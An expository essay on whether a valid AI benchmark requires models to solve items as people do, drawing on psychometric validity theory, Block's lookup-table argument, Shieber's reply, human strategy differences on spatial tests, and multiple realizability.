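# Whether a valid AI benchmark requires models to solve its items as people do

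## What a benchmark score claims, and what the dispute is about

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. People usually read a high score as evidence of an ability, such as reasoning, programming or skill at Go. Researchers disagree about whether the score is still evidence of that ability when a model reaches its right answers by a process no person would use. Their arguments draw on some seventy years of work in psychology about what test scores mean, and on newer attempts to find out how models produce their answers.

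Suppose three systems each score 100% on a test of sums with three-digit numbers. One adds the units, carries, and moves left, as children learn at school. Another looks up each answer in a stored table. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table with 810,000 entries covers every possible pair. Nobody adds the way the third system does. It divides each number by 11, 13 and 17 and keeps only the remainders. For 347 + 285, it gets 6, 9 and 7 from the first number and 10, 12 and 13 from the second. It adds these in pairs, subtracts the divisor from any total that is at least as large, and ends with 5, 8 and 3. Exactly one number below 2,431 (11 × 13 × 17) leaves those remainders, and it is 632, the right answer. No sum on the test exceeds 1,998, so the method never fails there.

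The three systems have identical scores, so the scores cannot show which of them can add. Testing them on longer sums helps somewhat. For 1,500 + 1,500, the carrying system gives 3,000 and the table has no entry. The remainder system's answer depends on its divisors. If it always uses the same three, it will answer 569, which is 3,000 minus 2,431, but if it uses more divisors as the numbers grow, it will be right at any length. Its results on three-digit sums would be the same in both cases.

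### Items, constructs and validity

Each sum on that test is a benchmark item, meaning one question or task. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives a typical item, which is to continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. A marking rule might assign an error of 0 to the answer 21 and 1 to any other answer. The test score is the average error over all the items.

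A test's construct is the ability its designers want to measure, such as the ability to add. Examiners infer that ability from the answers they observe, in two steps that are easily confused. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that has answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. The first step is to infer that the model would do about as well on further questions drawn in the same way. The second is to infer that it has strong reasoning ability, and so would cope with other wordings, other formats and the conditions of real use. A bigger test makes the estimate behind the first inference more precise but adds no support for the second.

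The second inference needs more evidence the further it reaches. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Claiming that the system will also answer textbook linear algebra questions is a modest step. Its accuracy on those questions is what they call a criterion, something an examiner can measure directly. Claiming that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much larger step, because mathematical reasoning is a construct and contest problems sample only part of it. Critics of benchmarks often omit their further point that a score too weak to support the broad claim may still be good evidence for a narrower one.

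Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test score. This definition follows *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the professional guidelines for human testing published by the American Educational Research Association and two other bodies. The 2014 edition calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, because evidence can support one interpretation of a score but not another. For all three adding systems, a perfect score is excellent evidence that the system gives correct three-digit sums, but much weaker evidence that it can add whole numbers.

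Designers of AI benchmarks often leave it vague what a score is meant to show. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. More than half had either a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure or no definition. For slightly under half, the designers reported no argument or data to show that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether a model's strange way of solving the items counts against the claim made for its score.

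### How scores and abilities come apart

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system scores on a test, from competence, which is the underlying capacity that the test should reveal. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while panic may cause a competent student to perform badly.

Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which examines whether the test-taker can keep track of what someone else wrongly believes. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still assign the higher probability to the correct continuation. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, for example when the human participants get instructions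 and practice trials and the model gets neither. Poor scores therefore need interpreting as much as good ones do, although the dispute here is mostly about good scores.

A shortcut is a strategy that gives right answers on the test items but fails on other tasks the construct covers. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases in which stray clues in an item, or prior familiarity with the material, let some people answer correctly without using the ability under test. One of his examples is a reading-comprehension passage that some candidates already know well. The AI equivalent in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter is a programming benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The scores reflect memorised solutions, even though the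 rankings barely change between runs and the benchmark passes every internal check.

An unfamiliar general strategy is one that people do not use but that works across the range of tasks the construct covers. If the construct is whole-number addition, the remainder method with a growing set of divisors is such a strategy. With three fixed divisors, the method is a shortcut because it then fails on some sums. A strategy is a shortcut if it fails somewhere in the construct's range, however strange or familiar it is, so that range must be specified before a strategy can be called a shortcut. The stored table is a shortcut for addition in general, but not for the construct "sums of three-digit numbers", since it covers every such sum.

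Examiners can investigate which kind of strategy produced a score by looking for response-process evidence, which shows how a test-taker reached its answers. With people, they track eye movements, time responses or ask candidates to think aloud. They can also study errors. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test of mathematical competence on which many students go wrong because they misread the question. Once an examiner notices this, they can no longer assume that a low score indicates weak mathematics. Researchers can study an AI model's errors in the same way, and they can also inspect its internal computation, which no examiner can do with a student.

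### Whether the process is part of the ability

Some abilities are process-defined constructs, meaning that their definition includes a way of doing the task. Sight-reading, for example, means playing a piece of music from the page without having practised it, so a performer who has drilled the piece may play every note correctly and show nothing about sight-reading. Mathematical reasoning is often understood in the same way. The American Educational Research Association's guidelines say that where a test is supposed to measure it, examiners need to know whether candidates are reasoning about the material or following a standard algorithm that works only on the particular items set.

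An outcome-defined construct is an ability defined only by reliably producing correct results over a stated range of tasks. Addition is one for someone who wants only correct sums, as from a calculator. Winning at Go is another, since the rules determine the winner regardless of how either player chose their moves. The same guidelines allow for such cases. A mathematical problem may be solvable in several ways, and if the construct concerns only whether the candidate solved it, the validity argument doesn't need to cover how.

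Process evidence is still useful for constructs defined by outcomes, because the stated range of tasks is nearly always larger than any test of it. For example, knowing that a system brings in new divisors as numbers grow is a good reason to trust it on sums that nobody has tried. The process matters there as evidence about further results. For sight-reading, the process matters because it is part of what the word means, so someone who uses a different process isn't sight-reading, however many notes they get right. Much of the dispute over benchmarks comes from people who treat process as evidence arguing with people who treat it as part of the definition.

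A construct defined by a process need not specify a human process. Sight-reading, for example, means playing an unfamiliar score without rehearsal, so a machine that plays such a score from a camera image would satisfy the definition. It is unclear from the word "reasoning" alone whether the process must be specifically human or whether any process that works from the given premises would count.

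The dispute is harder to resolve because the same ordinary word can name either type of construct. In one use, "reasoning" means reliably getting the right answers to problems such as syllogisms and number sequences. In another, it means reaching a conclusion from the premises by steps that bear on it, so a remembered answer is not reasoning even when it is correct. "Proving" also has two uses. It can mean producing a derivation that a proof-checking program accepts, which is a matter of outcome, but mathematicians may also use it to mean working out why a theorem is true.

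Two people can agree on every benchmark result and still disagree about whether the results show the ability in question. Cronbach and Meehl described this problem using the word "aggressiveness". If one psychologist uses it for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. They wanted anyone who proposes a test to spell out the theory behind the construct, so that others can accept or reject it. Developers who cite a benchmark score to claim that a model "can reason" should likewise explain their theory of reasoning, but they seldom do.

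### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists do not agree on what makes an interpretation of a score valid, and three accounts have shaped the discussion of AI benchmarks.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations that tie it to other constructs and to observable things. A test of proneness to anxiety gains support if its scores rise and fall with other signs of anxiety and show almost no relation to social class or career aims. Researchers validate the test by checking whether the observed pattern fits the network.

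Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, moved attention to the inferences people draw from scores. They held that an interpretation is valid to the extent that evidence and argument support both what someone takes the score to mean and how they use it. Kane, for example, examined seven assumptions behind a test used to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, thought both approaches had lost sight of a simpler idea, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They therefore thought researchers should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

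The accounts differ less in practice than they seem to. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter takes its definition of validity from Borsboom and its working method from Messick. All three accounts also value process evidence highly. Cronbach and Meehl call analysis of the factors behind test behaviour "a most important type of validation", and Messick suspects that studying the processes directly may provide the most illuminating evidence. None of the three definitions requires the process to be human, but Borsboom, Cronbach and Meehl, and Messick were writing about tests that people take, so they had little reason to raise the question.

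That background assumption is hard to carry over to AI. Freiesleben, who favours the nomological account for language models, would start from the network that psychologists have built for human abilities, partly because readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the benchmark's designers intend. He concedes that the human network may not transfer. In that network, strong reasoning goes with good working memory, but some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Such a result might mean that the reasoning benchmark is poor, or that reasoning relates to other abilities differently in models than in people, and the correlations alone do not show which.

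### Three views of an unfamiliar process

The dispute over AI benchmarks divides along a different line from these accounts, namely how much the process has to resemble a human one.

On the human-likeness view, a score supports the ability claim only if the model's process or errors resemble those of people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they argue that exams written for people are valid tests of a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. On the generality view, any process will do if it works across the range of tasks the construct covers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue for this in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* by contrasting a table of memorised sums with a general but non-human algorithm for addition. On the outcome view, only correct results matter to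 the claim. The psychologist Anne Anastasi came close to this view when she warned against confusing a test's validity with an analysis of what determines the behaviour, in a passage that Cronbach and Meehl quote in order to disagree with it. Elsewhere in her article, however, she supported broader interpretations of scores.

The three views differ on which of the three adding systems can add. On the human-likeness view, only the system that carries digits can. On the generality view, the remainder system can too, provided that it brings in new divisors as the numbers grow, but the table cannot once "add" covers more than three-digit numbers. Someone who holds the outcome view would credit all three with three-digit addition, and would test any larger claim by marking their answers to longer sums, without asking how the systems work.

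## A lookup table that passes every test

The stored table fails on longer sums because it has no entries for them. A table with an entry for every question anyone could ask would never fail in that way. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used an imaginary table of this kind to argue that perfect behaviour is not enough for intelligence. His argument is a serious problem for the outcome view, but it supports the human-likeness view much less than it first appears to.

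### Block's machine

Block argued against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords and returning stock phrases. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore took the judge out of the definition. In the best version he could find for his opponents, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. A system that just got lucky with the remarks it received would not qualify.

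Block then described a hypothetical machine that meets the definition. Its conversations last at most one hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team with ample time and money would write out every conversation in which everything the second party says is sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and store the list in the machine.

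When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types the fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could say, so it is intelligent according to the definition. Yet it only matches strings of text, and Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A longer test wouldn't rule the machine out, because for any length set in advance the team could have written a longer list.

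Block concludes that the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. He holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, and he calls this doctrine psychologism.

The argument works only if the reader agrees that the machine is unintelligent, and Block supports that judgement with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. His play is brilliant, but nobody who knew the method would take it as evidence of his intelligence. Block says that we usually judge intelligence by performance, but that our ordinary concept of intelligence allows for misleading performances.

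Block attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its elementary processing, not to its borrowing from programmers. He adds in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without programmers.

### Why the process need not be human

Block expected readers to suspect him of prejudice in favour of human minds, so he imagined Martians who behave just as people do. The two species trade, enjoy each other's films and write for each other's journals. Psychologists on both sides then discover that Martian minds work very differently. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians were not intelligent.

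The table and the Martians are consistent because the argument rules out only one source of intelligence, searching a list of ready-made replies. It leaves open every other process, including many that no person uses. Block says the machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more about it. He also doubts that all intelligent behaviour comes from any single kind of processing, which puts him close to multiple realizability, the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same ability.

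A defender of the human-likeness view therefore needs a further argument to show that the process must be like ours, and not just something other than a lookup table. Block's machine is a more serious problem for the outcome view, at least for constructs like intelligence and reasoning, if they are defined partly by process. It is no objection to a construct defined only by outcomes. Someone who wants only correct three-digit sums can use the table of 810,000 entries whether or not it is intelligent.

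### How fast the table grows

That table is small enough for any phone. But there are 9 × 10^(n−1) numbers with n digits, and a table of their sums needs an entry for every pair, so each extra digit makes the table 100 times larger. For twenty-digit numbers it needs about 8.1 × 10^39 entries. Each answer takes about 70 bits to store, so even at a terabit per cubic centimetre, the table would fill about 500 times the volume of the Earth. Storing duplicates such as 347 + 285 and 285 + 347 only once would roughly halve that.

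The addition method that children learn hardly grows as the numbers get longer. It needs the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and going from three digits to twenty adds only seventeen columns.

An examiner can use this difference without knowing anything about how people add. If a system reliably gives correct answers to twenty-digit sums chosen at random, it isn't looking them up, because nobody could realistically build a computer that holds the whole table. A system that had stored only 10^20 of the sums would have the answer to about one question in 8 × 10^19.

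The computer scientist Hector Levesque built a thought experiment on the same arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). A person who can't add sits in a room with an instruction book and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One possible book gives the total for every list. It needs 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Another is a short pamphlet with a table for adding single digits and instructions for carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

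Levesque also imagines a stranger book, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The reader treats each ten-digit number as a single digit, looks up the sums and carries as usual. No school teaches this method, and its table has 10^20 entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. He still counts it as addition, despite the large table, because the procedure extends easily to longer lists and longer numbers. He would accept even a "bizarre" method that took the numbers apart and worked for any list. His real example is a multiplication method published in 1962, which looks quite unlike the school method but is still clearly multiplication. It multiplies two n-digit numbers in roughly n^1.58 steps, while the school method takes about n^2.

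A large range of tasks rules out lookup, but not every faulty method. Suppose a system adds column by column but loses any carry that has to pass through six or more consecutive columns that each add up to nine. Fewer than one random twenty-digit sum in 100,000 would reveal the fault, so the system would very probably score 100% on a test of 1,000 sums, even though its method isn't fully general.

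### Shieber's reply and Block's defence

A lookup table for conversation would need far more entries than one for addition. Block worked from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's test uses 100, there are 10^1500 possible strings of sentences.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) uses numbers like these to argue that passing a test can be evidence of how a machine produces its answers. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible and that passing the test therefore can never strictly prove intelligence. He asks what a judge may reasonably conclude when an actual machine passes.

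His argument starts by supposing that the judge draws k conversations at random from all possible ones, and that the machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have a probability below e^(−k/16) of doing this well. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The judge can therefore be confident that the machine would handle a large share of the conversations that never took place.

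The space needed to store replies to the sampled conversations grows only in proportion to their length, but the space needed to store replies to half of all possible conversations grows exponentially and soon exceeds what the universe can hold. Shieber takes 10^200 bits as a generous limit on that capacity. A table of that size could cover conversations containing about 670 bits of information, which he converts to 140 words of English, or less than a minute of speech. If the limit were 10^1200 bits, the figure would rise only to about 800 words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) shortened the time further by allowing for how long signals take to cross the store. He calculated that a memorising machine could pass a test of at most about 27 seconds, or under six seconds if the machine had a radius of one mile and stored a terabit per cubic centimetre.

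Block had already considered the objection that his machine was too big to exist. He replied that it only needs to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. A definition of "life" that implied paper clips were alive would be wrong even if its critics had no better one. He also noted that adding "and without an exponentially large store" to rescue the behavioural definition puts a condition on the process, which is what he wanted its defenders to concede.

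Block's argument was weaker when he suggested that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter can be divided.

Otherwise the two positions are compatible. Block asks whether intelligence consists in behaving well, while Shieber asks how strongly good behaviour supports the belief that a system is intelligent. Shieber says that he has answered one objection to the Turing test, but that he has not shown that passing it is sufficient for intelligence.

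It is less clear what a system must have if it isn't a table. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes one answer, that nobody could explain how a compact program converses so well without supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Block imagined a possible counterexample, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. It needs no exponentially large store, but he thought it arguably unintelligent because it would be computing trajectories rather than thinking about the conversation. He had similar doubts about a robot that works out your replies from a description of your psychology, though Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that his claim about the robot went too far. The particle computer still shows that ruling out lookup leaves many kinds of process possible.

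### Reading a real benchmark score

Shieber's argument matters more than Block's defence when interpreting a real benchmark score. AI models are physical systems with limited storage, and the reader wants to know what the score makes likely. A machine that is merely conceivable does little to change what is likely. Block's argument is still a reason not to equate a perfect score with the ability being tested.

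Shieber's argument depends on conditions that benchmarks often break. The judge has to draw the questions at random from the whole range of possible questions and keep them secret from the system. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which a presenter sticks to topics the program was designed to handle. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell the demo from an honest test.

A benchmark may be unintentionally rigged if its questions were in a model's training data. A lookup table needs only 500 entries to cover a fixed test of 500 questions, however many other questions the test could have included. Block's machine is impossible to build for open conversation, but a small version is easy to build for a published test.

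The model described earlier answered 430 of 500 questions correctly, or 86%. If 300 of the questions were in its training data and it remembered all the answers, it got 130 of the other 200 right, or 65%. Remembered answers can't explain that 65%, so it is still evidence of something more than memory. If 430 of the questions had leaked, memory alone could explain the whole score. A model may have seen a question and still be able to work out the answer, so a leak doesn't prove that it relied on memory. But we can no longer tell from the score whether it did, which is one reason examiners write new questions.

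Language models probably recall some answers and work out others. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that their behaviour comes partly from internal representations, and not entirely from memorisation and table lookup. By representations he means states that carry information about some feature and that the model uses to respond reliably to it. If he is right, asking whether a model as a whole is a lookup table is of little use, because it may recall the answer to one benchmark item and work out the next.

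A mix of lookup and simple rules is harder to rule out than pure lookup. Block suggested that a machine with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well on the Turing test as most people, who get bored and misread things. The benchmark equivalent would be a model with stored answers to familiar questions and rules of thumb for similar ones. Such a model could easily fit in memory, so calculating the size of a lookup table can't rule it out, even if every question on the test is new.

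## People who solve the same test item in different ways

A person taking a test may remember one answer, work out the next and reach a third by a rule of thumb. Two people with the same score may have used quite different methods. Psychologists have studied such differences for decades, especially on tests of spatial ability, and have found that people use several processes on these tests. That is a problem for the human-likeness view, which needs a human process to compare a model's process with.

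### Rotating, comparing and counting

In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes and asked whether each pair showed one object from two angles or an object and its mirror image. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees between the two angles. The usual explanation is that they turn a mental image of one object at a steady speed until it lines up with the other.

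Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter at first explained these response times without mental rotation. They tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that larger angles took longer because people had to look back and forth more often to compare the objects' features.

By 1985 Just and Carpenter accepted that people mentally rotate images, but they saw this as one of several strategies. They studied a test whose items each show two cubes with a letter on every visible face. The test-taker decides whether both drawings could show the same cube. They compared people of high and low spatial ability, recorded their response times, their eye movements and their own accounts of what they did, and wrote computer simulations of both groups.

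Some people turned the cube around the vertical, horizontal or depth axis. Others used whatever axis suited the item, such as a line through two opposite corners, where one turn of 120 degrees can replace two quarter-turns around the standard axes. People could also avoid rotation altogether by noticing, for example, that the top of the A points towards the B and checking the other cube for the same relation, which stays the same however the cube is turned. Just and Carpenter thought that people of low spatial ability had particular trouble keeping an image in mind while turning it.

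In *Models of Strategy and Strategy-Shifting in Spatial Visualization Performance*, Kyllonen (1981) examined people one at a time. He developed this work with David Lohman and Dan Woltz in a 1984 paper. Thirty male school and college students memorised a shape, mentally combined it with other shapes, and compared the result with a new drawing. The researchers timed each step and wrote equations to predict the times under different strategies. For example, a student who memorises a shape piece by piece should take longer when the shape has more pieces.

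At every step, different equations fitted different students. Some students were best fitted by equations in which they switched strategies as the items changed. For memorising and combining shapes, only students with a particular profile of abilities used the most efficient strategy. They seemed to choose more casually for the comparison step, but the abilities that helped them there depended on the strategy they chose. An equation fitted to the average times of all thirty students might not have described any of them.

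*Ability and sex differences in spatial thinking* (Hegarty, 2017) gives the most detailed figures, for the standard pencil-and-paper mental rotation test. Each of the test's 20 items shows a target object and four candidates, two of which are the target seen from another angle. A test-taker scores a point only by marking both. In half of the items, the wrong candidates are mirror images of the target, as in Shepard and Metzler's task, and in the other half they are objects of a different shape.

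Hegarty asked 47 students to think aloud during the second half of the test and then to describe what they had done. Nearly all of them rotated images, but they used an average of 1.87 strategies per item. The table lists the strategies they described afterwards and how each correlated with the total score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Strategy | What the student does | Students reporting it | Correlation with score |
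|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | Turns an image of the object | 43 (91%) | −0.05 |
| Perspective taking | Imagines looking from another position | 9 (19%) | −0.25 |
| Counting cubes | Counts the cubes in each arm | 20 (43%) | −0.16 |
| Local turns | Describes the direction of each arm | 16 (34%) | −0.10 |
| Global shape | Checks, for example, whether the two end arms are parallel | 13 (28%) | 0.37 |

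Only the global-shape figure is statistically significant. If the target's end arms are parallel and a candidate's are perpendicular, they are different objects, so the student can eliminate the candidate without rotating anything. Earlier researchers had associated this trick with weak students who couldn't rotate images. Hegarty found that some of the best scorers used it too, which left them more time for the mirror-image items. Counting the cubes in successive arms wastes time because the counts don't distinguish the objects.

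Thinking aloud might have changed how the students worked, so Hegarty ran a second study in which 50 chemistry students took the whole test before answering questions about strategy. The correlation between using the global-shape strategy and test scores was weaker this time, at 0.25, and could have been due to chance. Students who turned the object as a whole tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38), while turning it piece by piece was almost unrelated to scores (0.05).

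These are small studies, and a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores. An experiment by Alexander Boone and Hegarty gives better evidence that the global-shape strategy itself raises scores. They taught people the strategy for versions of Shepard and Metzler's task in which the wrong answers had a different shape, and performance improved.

It is less clear whether having many strategies helps. In both of Hegarty's studies, the number of strategies students used had almost no correlation with their scores. *Strategy selection versus flexibility*, however, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people showed either a "fixating" or a "switching" pattern, and the switching pattern was associated with high performance. Moving one's eyes between figures isn't the same as changing strategy, so the results may be compatible.

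Hegarty concluded that the test measures both the capacity to transform spatial images and the ability to notice features that make the transformation unnecessary. According to *Developing an ACT-R Model of Mental Manipulation*, other researchers had already renamed a test of spatial rotation because people's spoken accounts revealed a variety of strategies.

### What test theorists concluded

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson separated two questions that validity research had tended to treat as one. She used "construct representation" for the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items, and "nomothetic span" for how the scores relate to other measures, such as grades or other tests. Researchers study construct representation by changing the items and seeing how difficulty or response time changes, and they study nomothetic span by comparing people.

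A mental process can be part of how people solve a test without explaining why some score higher than others. Suppose everyone rotates images equally well. Items with larger angles will take longer, which shows that people are using rotation, but it will have nothing to do with who scores highest. Something similar probably explains why mental rotation did not correlate with success in Hegarty's first study, where 43 of the 47 students reported using it, leaving only four to compare them with.

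A score can predict grades for years without anyone knowing how people get it. Hegarty cites evidence that spatial ability predicts success in science and engineering independently of verbal and mathematical ability. Her finding that students use several strategies doesn't invalidate that evidence, but it does affect the explanation, since engineers' advantage might come from their mental imagery, their ability to notice useful features, or both.

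Embretson later asked, in *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, whether changing an item's features to alter how people solve it also changes which background abilities go with success. If it does, a redesigned spatial test might keep the same name and average score yet favour different people.

The guidelines of the American Educational Research Association and its partners call for evidence of how test-takers reach their answers when an interpretation of the scores assumes something about that process. Concluding that a student is good at rotating mental images assumes that the student solved the items that way, and Hegarty's results weaken that assumption. A prediction that the student will probably do well in engineering can rest on past correlations between scores and success in engineering alone.

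Under the same guidelines, wide differences in process may be a reason to reconsider a test's format, and comparing the processes of different groups can show whether something irrelevant affects one group's scores more than another's. The mental rotation test is an obvious candidate for such a comparison because it shows one of the largest known sex differences of any cognitive test. In Hegarty's first study, men scored higher on average (13.3, against 10.9 for women), but they were also more likely to report the global-shape strategy (11 of 24 men, against 2 of 23 women). When Boone and Hegarty taught that strategy to everyone, in the version of the test where it works, the sex difference was no longer evident. The scores alone therefore can't establish that the usual gap is only a difference in imagery.

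Standard statistical models of test scores make such differences hard to see, since they place everyone on one scale. *Resolving Mixtures of Strategies in Spatial Visualization Tasks* (Mislevy, Wingersky and colleagues, 1990) instead treats test-takers as a mixture of groups with different strategies. Its example is a spatial task that people can solve either by rotation or by a non-spatial rule. A large angle should make an item harder for someone who rotates, but not necessarily for someone who applies the rule. The pattern of a person's answers can therefore be a clue to their strategy even if they never describe it. Researchers using this method must think of the strategies beforehand, which is harder with an AI model because it may use one that no person uses.

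People who solve items differently might still differ in a single ability. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden allowed for this possibility in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). A latent variable is an attribute, such as spatial ability, that researchers infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. They argued that differences in a latent variable can cause differences in scores between people, but that this doesn't establish how the attribute works inside any one person.

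Their reasoning starts from the data researchers usually have, which is one set of answers from each of many people. A model fitted to those answers may support the claim that Ann outscored Ben because she has more spatial ability, but it contains no information about what happened in Ann's head as she chose an answer. Ann could be rotating images while Ben looks for parallel arms, and the model would not show it. To learn how either of them solves the items, researchers would have to model that person's process explicitly.

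The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each person. To predict what would happen if Ben had more spatial ability, we need to know what would change in him. He might rotate images faster or spot more parallel arms, and these changes would affect his answers differently. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions these models require. So the idea of one ability with several processes is coherent, but a good statistical fit doesn't establish that a particular test measures such an ability.

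### Multiple realizability

Philosophers had made a more general version of this claim before Embretson. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a particular brain state. The theory implies that a human, a reptile and an octopus must all be in the same physical and chemical state whenever they are in pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely because their nervous systems are built so differently. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by how it relates to a creature's inputs, behaviour and other states. Different physical states, which philosophers call realizers of pain, could then play the same role. This is the thesis of multiple realizability.

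Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Economists have a law that bad money drives out good. Money may consist of coins, paper or strings of shells, and no physical property makes all of them money. The law holds whatever the money is made of, so physical laws about metal and shell can't replace economics. Fodor thought the same was true of psychology. If he was right, spatial ability could be a real attribute even if no single mechanism produced it.

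William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that such examples depend on an unfair comparison. Philosophers describe the mental state coarsely, so that an octopus and a person both count as hungry, but describe the brain so finely that no two species match. Neuroscientists, by contrast, compare brain areas across species and identify them partly by their function. Hunger in an octopus probably also differs from human hunger when it is described as finely as the brain states are, and the brain states may have a good deal in common when they are described as coarsely as hunger is.

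The number of strategies people use on the mental rotation test also depends on how finely the strategies are divided. In Hegarty's second study, 31 students reported turning the object as a whole and 26 reported turning it piece by piece, with 11 reporting both. About nine in ten students shared a process if both methods count as mental rotation, but most used only one of the two if they count separately. The claim that a model doesn't solve an item as people do is similarly vague until someone specifies how finely to compare their methods.

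Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things realize the same kind in different ways only if they differ in how they do what makes them members of that kind. A red corkscrew and a blue one don't count as different realizations, because colour has no part in removing corks. A corkscrew with a lever and one with a rack and gears may count. Polger and Shapiro think genuine cases are much rarer than philosophers had supposed, though they don't deny that some exist.

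Under their test, the school method and the remainder method reach correct sums in relevantly different ways, which is plausible. Levesque's instruction book, which treats ten-digit numbers as single digits, is harder to classify. Nobody adds this way, and the book's table is vastly larger than a child's, but it is still used to look up sums and carry. One could reasonably call this the school method with bigger digits, differing from the human method only in scale.

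### Kim's jade argument

In a 1992 paper, Jaegwon Kim argued, using jade as an example, that if mental kinds can be realized in very different ways, they would be poor kinds for science.

Jade is either jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, or nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, often with iron. The two minerals look alike, and people long took them for one substance.

Suppose geologists examine many samples of jade, find that all of them are green, and then learn from their records that every sample was jadeite. They have good evidence that jadeite is green, but not that jade in general is, because they have never examined nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

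Kim argues that the samples no longer support the general claim that jade is green. That claim implies that nephrite is green, so if the samples supported it, they would give the geologists a reason to believe that too, and observing a different mineral can't do that on its own. In Kim's terms, jade is not projectible, meaning that what someone learns from examined cases doesn't extend to unexamined ones.

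Density shows the danger more clearly than colour, since much nephrite is green too. Jadeite weighs about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre and nephrite about 2.95. Someone who had measured the density of a thousand pieces of jadeite would have a precise figure for "jade" that was wrong for every piece of nephrite, and measuring another thousand would make the figure more precise without correcting it.

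Kim then supposed that pain is realized by one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and another in Martians, and that these states differ as much as the two minerals do. Scientists group things into kinds by what they can cause. Kim held that on any particular occasion, a pain can cause exactly what the physical state that realizes it can cause. So if the human and Martian states are very different, there is no reason to expect findings about human pain to hold for Martians.

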